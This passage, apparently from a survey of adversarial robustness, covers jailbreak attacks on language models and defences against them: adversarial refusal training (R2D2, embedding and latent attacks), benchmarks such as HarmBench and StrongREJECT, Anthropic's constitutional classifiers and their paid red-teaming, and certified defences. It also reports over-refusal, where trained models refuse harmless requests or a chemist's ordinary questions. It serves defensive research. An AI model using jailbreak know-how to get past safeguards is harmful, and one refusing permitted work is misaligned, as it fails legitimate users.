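A defender can add sets of allowed changes in all these ways and still count every wrong answer equally. Union accuracy, like robust accuracy, does not depend on which wrong answer the network gives.

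Wu and colleagues made their training attack untargeted so that the defender would not need to know the attacker's goals. One of their illustrations of the rectangle attack turns a stop sign into a yield sign. In the cost matrix given earlier, that error has a harm of 4, compared with 10 for "speed limit". After rectangle training, stickers still fooled the network on about four of the 40 signs. The total harm could be from 16 to 40, depending on which wrong answers the network gave, and the accuracy figure does not record those.

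Luo and colleagues' cost matrix, which takes account of harm, made stop signs harder to misread under small changes spread over the picture, but they did not test it against stickers.

In principle, a defender could handle both by searching each set of changes for each harmful wrong answer, then training on the most harmful result. With three sets of changes and all 42 wrong answers in GTSRB, this would take 126 searches for each picture. If only two wrong answers were dangerous, it would take six.

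Recent work on image classifiers has addressed different kinds of change and different kinds of error separately. Dai and colleagues, *Robust CurveMoE* and *S2O* combine several kinds of change but measure success by whether the answer is correct. Xin and colleagues' 2025 certificates distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones but cover only L2 changes. MalSets, the 2026 malware detector described earlier, comes closer to addressing both, because it guards against the error attackers want and a kind of change they can make. But because there is only one such error, its designers did not have to weigh several harmful answers against each other.

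## Language models: average refusal and protection against the gravest requests

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, so no one could fill in a cost matrix for all of them. Developers instead train models to refuse harmful requests, and the error they want to prevent is compliance. An attack, often called a jailbreak, is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model that should have refused.

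*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which can be any text, from attacks on images, which make small changes to an input and keep its meaning. Adversarial training makes an image classifier's output change more smoothly with its input, but it restricts what a language model can write.

Jailbreaks are usually targeted, because the attacker wants a particular harmful answer. Training against jailbreaks could therefore give more weight to the gravest requests, but the main methods weight all harmful requests equally.

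### Training a model to refuse under attack

Mazeika and colleagues' own defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), was the first adversarial training to improve a language model's resistance to a range of attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful answer it should produce, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Use the model's gradients to alter their text so that the harmful answers become more likely.
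3. Adjust the weights to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answers less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, so that the model stays useful.

For each attacked prompt, the loss in the third step is

−log p(refusal) − log(1 − p(harmful answer)).

Building one attack from scratch took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, so R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves them a little at a time. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently.

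*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoids the slow search for text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The paper's attack changes these numbers directly, using ten gradient steps much like PGD's. The budget for each token is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The altered embeddings need not correspond to real words, but training on them still protected models against attacks written in text. Measured in passes through the model, this training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

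Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, such as one for a story, when they had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in its training data. The model had partly learned to recognise the form of a request instead of its harm. Their own models refused far fewer harmless requests, although a larger budget still made a model more robust and less useful.

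In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues attack the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Their main version targets a specific unwanted answer. An untargeted version protected about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. They also used the targeted version to remove hidden behaviours and particular kinds of unwanted knowledge, so a developer can aim it at a chosen harm.

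The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The averages cover six tests, including one that uses the harmful request unaltered. The last column is the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| Training | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
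| Attacks on embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

The last row combines two kinds of attack, so it does not show how much the attacks on activations added. The true success rates may be lower than those shown, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader counted as harmful were not. On an older model, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer hours of processor time, which better indicates what a developer would pay.

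*MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on the prompt's text with attacks on the embeddings, and finds that generating new attacks during training is crucial, as it is for images. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that training on short strings added to the prompt can protect against much longer ones, up to a length that grows as the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a greatly simplified model to explain why training on altered embeddings helps protect against attacks in text.

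Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings of harmful requests. They blame training sets that cover too few of the ways people might ask. They use a second language model to generate more varied prompts and answers, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. Training on more varied requests could help against every kind of harm, but would not by itself provide extra protection against the gravest ones.

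### One success rate for very different harms

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain the harmful behaviour. A classifier scores each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark covers 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, which include copyright violations as well as chemical and biological weapons and drugs. An average over all of them gives a copied song lyric the same weight as help with a weapon, so the model with the better average can be the more dangerous one, as with robust accuracy.

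Averaging over models also hides which harms each one resists. Mazeika and colleagues found fairly similar success rates across categories when they averaged over models, but substantial differences between individual models. Their test for copyright was stricter, because an answer had to contain the protected text, while in other categories a clear attempt was enough, even if the answer was wrong. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites the inclusion of copyright as an example of how vaguely the field defines robustness.

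Current models seem to treat harms differently when they are not under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crimes, 3.65% of those about indiscriminate weapons and 20.31% of those about sexual content. Jailbreaks removed most of this difference, bringing the rates for all hazards to between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for weapons therefore at least quadrupled, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly, to 17.67%.

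The percentages for plain requests are all consistent with 192 answers per hazard, which would make 1.56% only three answers. Even so, the increase for weapons is too large to dismiss as chance. A model's caution about grave requests in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that it will resist a jailbreak that makes the same requests.

Success rates also depend on who or what judges the answers. Mazeika and colleagues' classifier agreed with people on 93% of answers, while several earlier ones agreed on only 64% to 75%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success. A developer who chooses a model from such a ranking needs to know what the judge counted as a success.

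### Grading how useful the answer is

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which appeared in 2024, replaces pass-or-fail scoring with a grade. A language model judges whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, with both ratings first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

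Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise. An answer with no specific information that would help the user counts as a refusal and scores zero. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.375, and one rated 4 and 5 scores 0.875. A pass-or-fail test could count both as complete successes.

Grading matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4, one attack reduced its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive a poor answer. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately ignore this because they want to measure whether a model attempts a harmful task, regardless of whether it can complete it. That is sensible for testing a refusal mechanism, but it overstates the harm when the answers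 don't work.

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and the judge may lack the expertise to notice. The instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also tell the judge to prefer the higher rating when unsure. More importantly for unequal harms, the score measures the quality of the answer, not the gravity of the request, so detailed help with a petty fraud can score as high as detailed help with a biological weapon. A tester could weight each score by the gravity of the request, as a cost matrix weights a classifier's errors, but someone would again have to set the weights.

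### Classifiers for the gravest requests

Anthropic's more selective approach, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), adds separate classifiers that block prompts and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

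The main aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which obtain detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. If a weapon took ten independent steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6%. An expert who needed help with only one step would still have a 60% chance of getting it. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation that also allows for partial answers, and they describe it as illustrative.

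To test a prototype, researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The researchers graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers at least half as detailed as that model's on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six.

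The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%. Another, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. People had not tried to break either improved version, so the 3,000 hours of testing are evidence only about the prototype, not about the versions with low refusal rates.

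Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate prompt check with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. They then saved computation by checking everything with a small classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, which adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

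The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
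| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is about 29-fold relative to the previous system. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues describe is relative to their own exchange classifier. They also contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, although the table gives 0.073% for the version of the previous system they tested.

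The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. No one found a universal jailbreak in the final test, which lasted about 1,700 hours, whereas testers had found four for the previous system. But paid testers had also failed to find an attack that made the two-stage version answer every question in full detail, and outside experts later broke it with substantial effort.

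A low average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on activations flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A chemist may therefore be refused far more often than once in 2,000 requests.

These classifiers distinguish between fields of harm, but give equal weight to every question within a field. In the 2025 test, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and over 30 on the easiest, and an attacker may need one answer much more than another. The classifiers also protect only against the harms their designers listed, much as strategic training protects against the aims its designers assumed. A developer can add a field by rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without retraining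 the model they guard. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also concentrates its checks on grave harms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of its systems uses a fast classifier to find conversations about biology, then applies a check that needs more computation.

### No agreed budget and no practical certificate

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines worst-case robustness over a specified neighbourhood of an input. For images, the perturbation budget sets that neighbourhood, but text has no agreed equivalent. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. The budget that Xhonneux and colleagues set for embeddings limits only the attacks used in training, not what a user can type.

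A certificate has little practical value without a budget that describes real attackers. SmoothLLM, the first method to offer a certificate against jailbreaks, adapts randomised smoothing to text by changing characters at random. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure based on measurements of known attacks, so the guarantee could fail for a new attack.

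Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove random parts of the prompt instead. They report that this lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. Their certificate covers changes to a limited number of tokens (an L0 budget). It can show that a small edit to a particular prompt will not defeat the safeguard, but an attacker can write a completely different prompt asking for the same thing.
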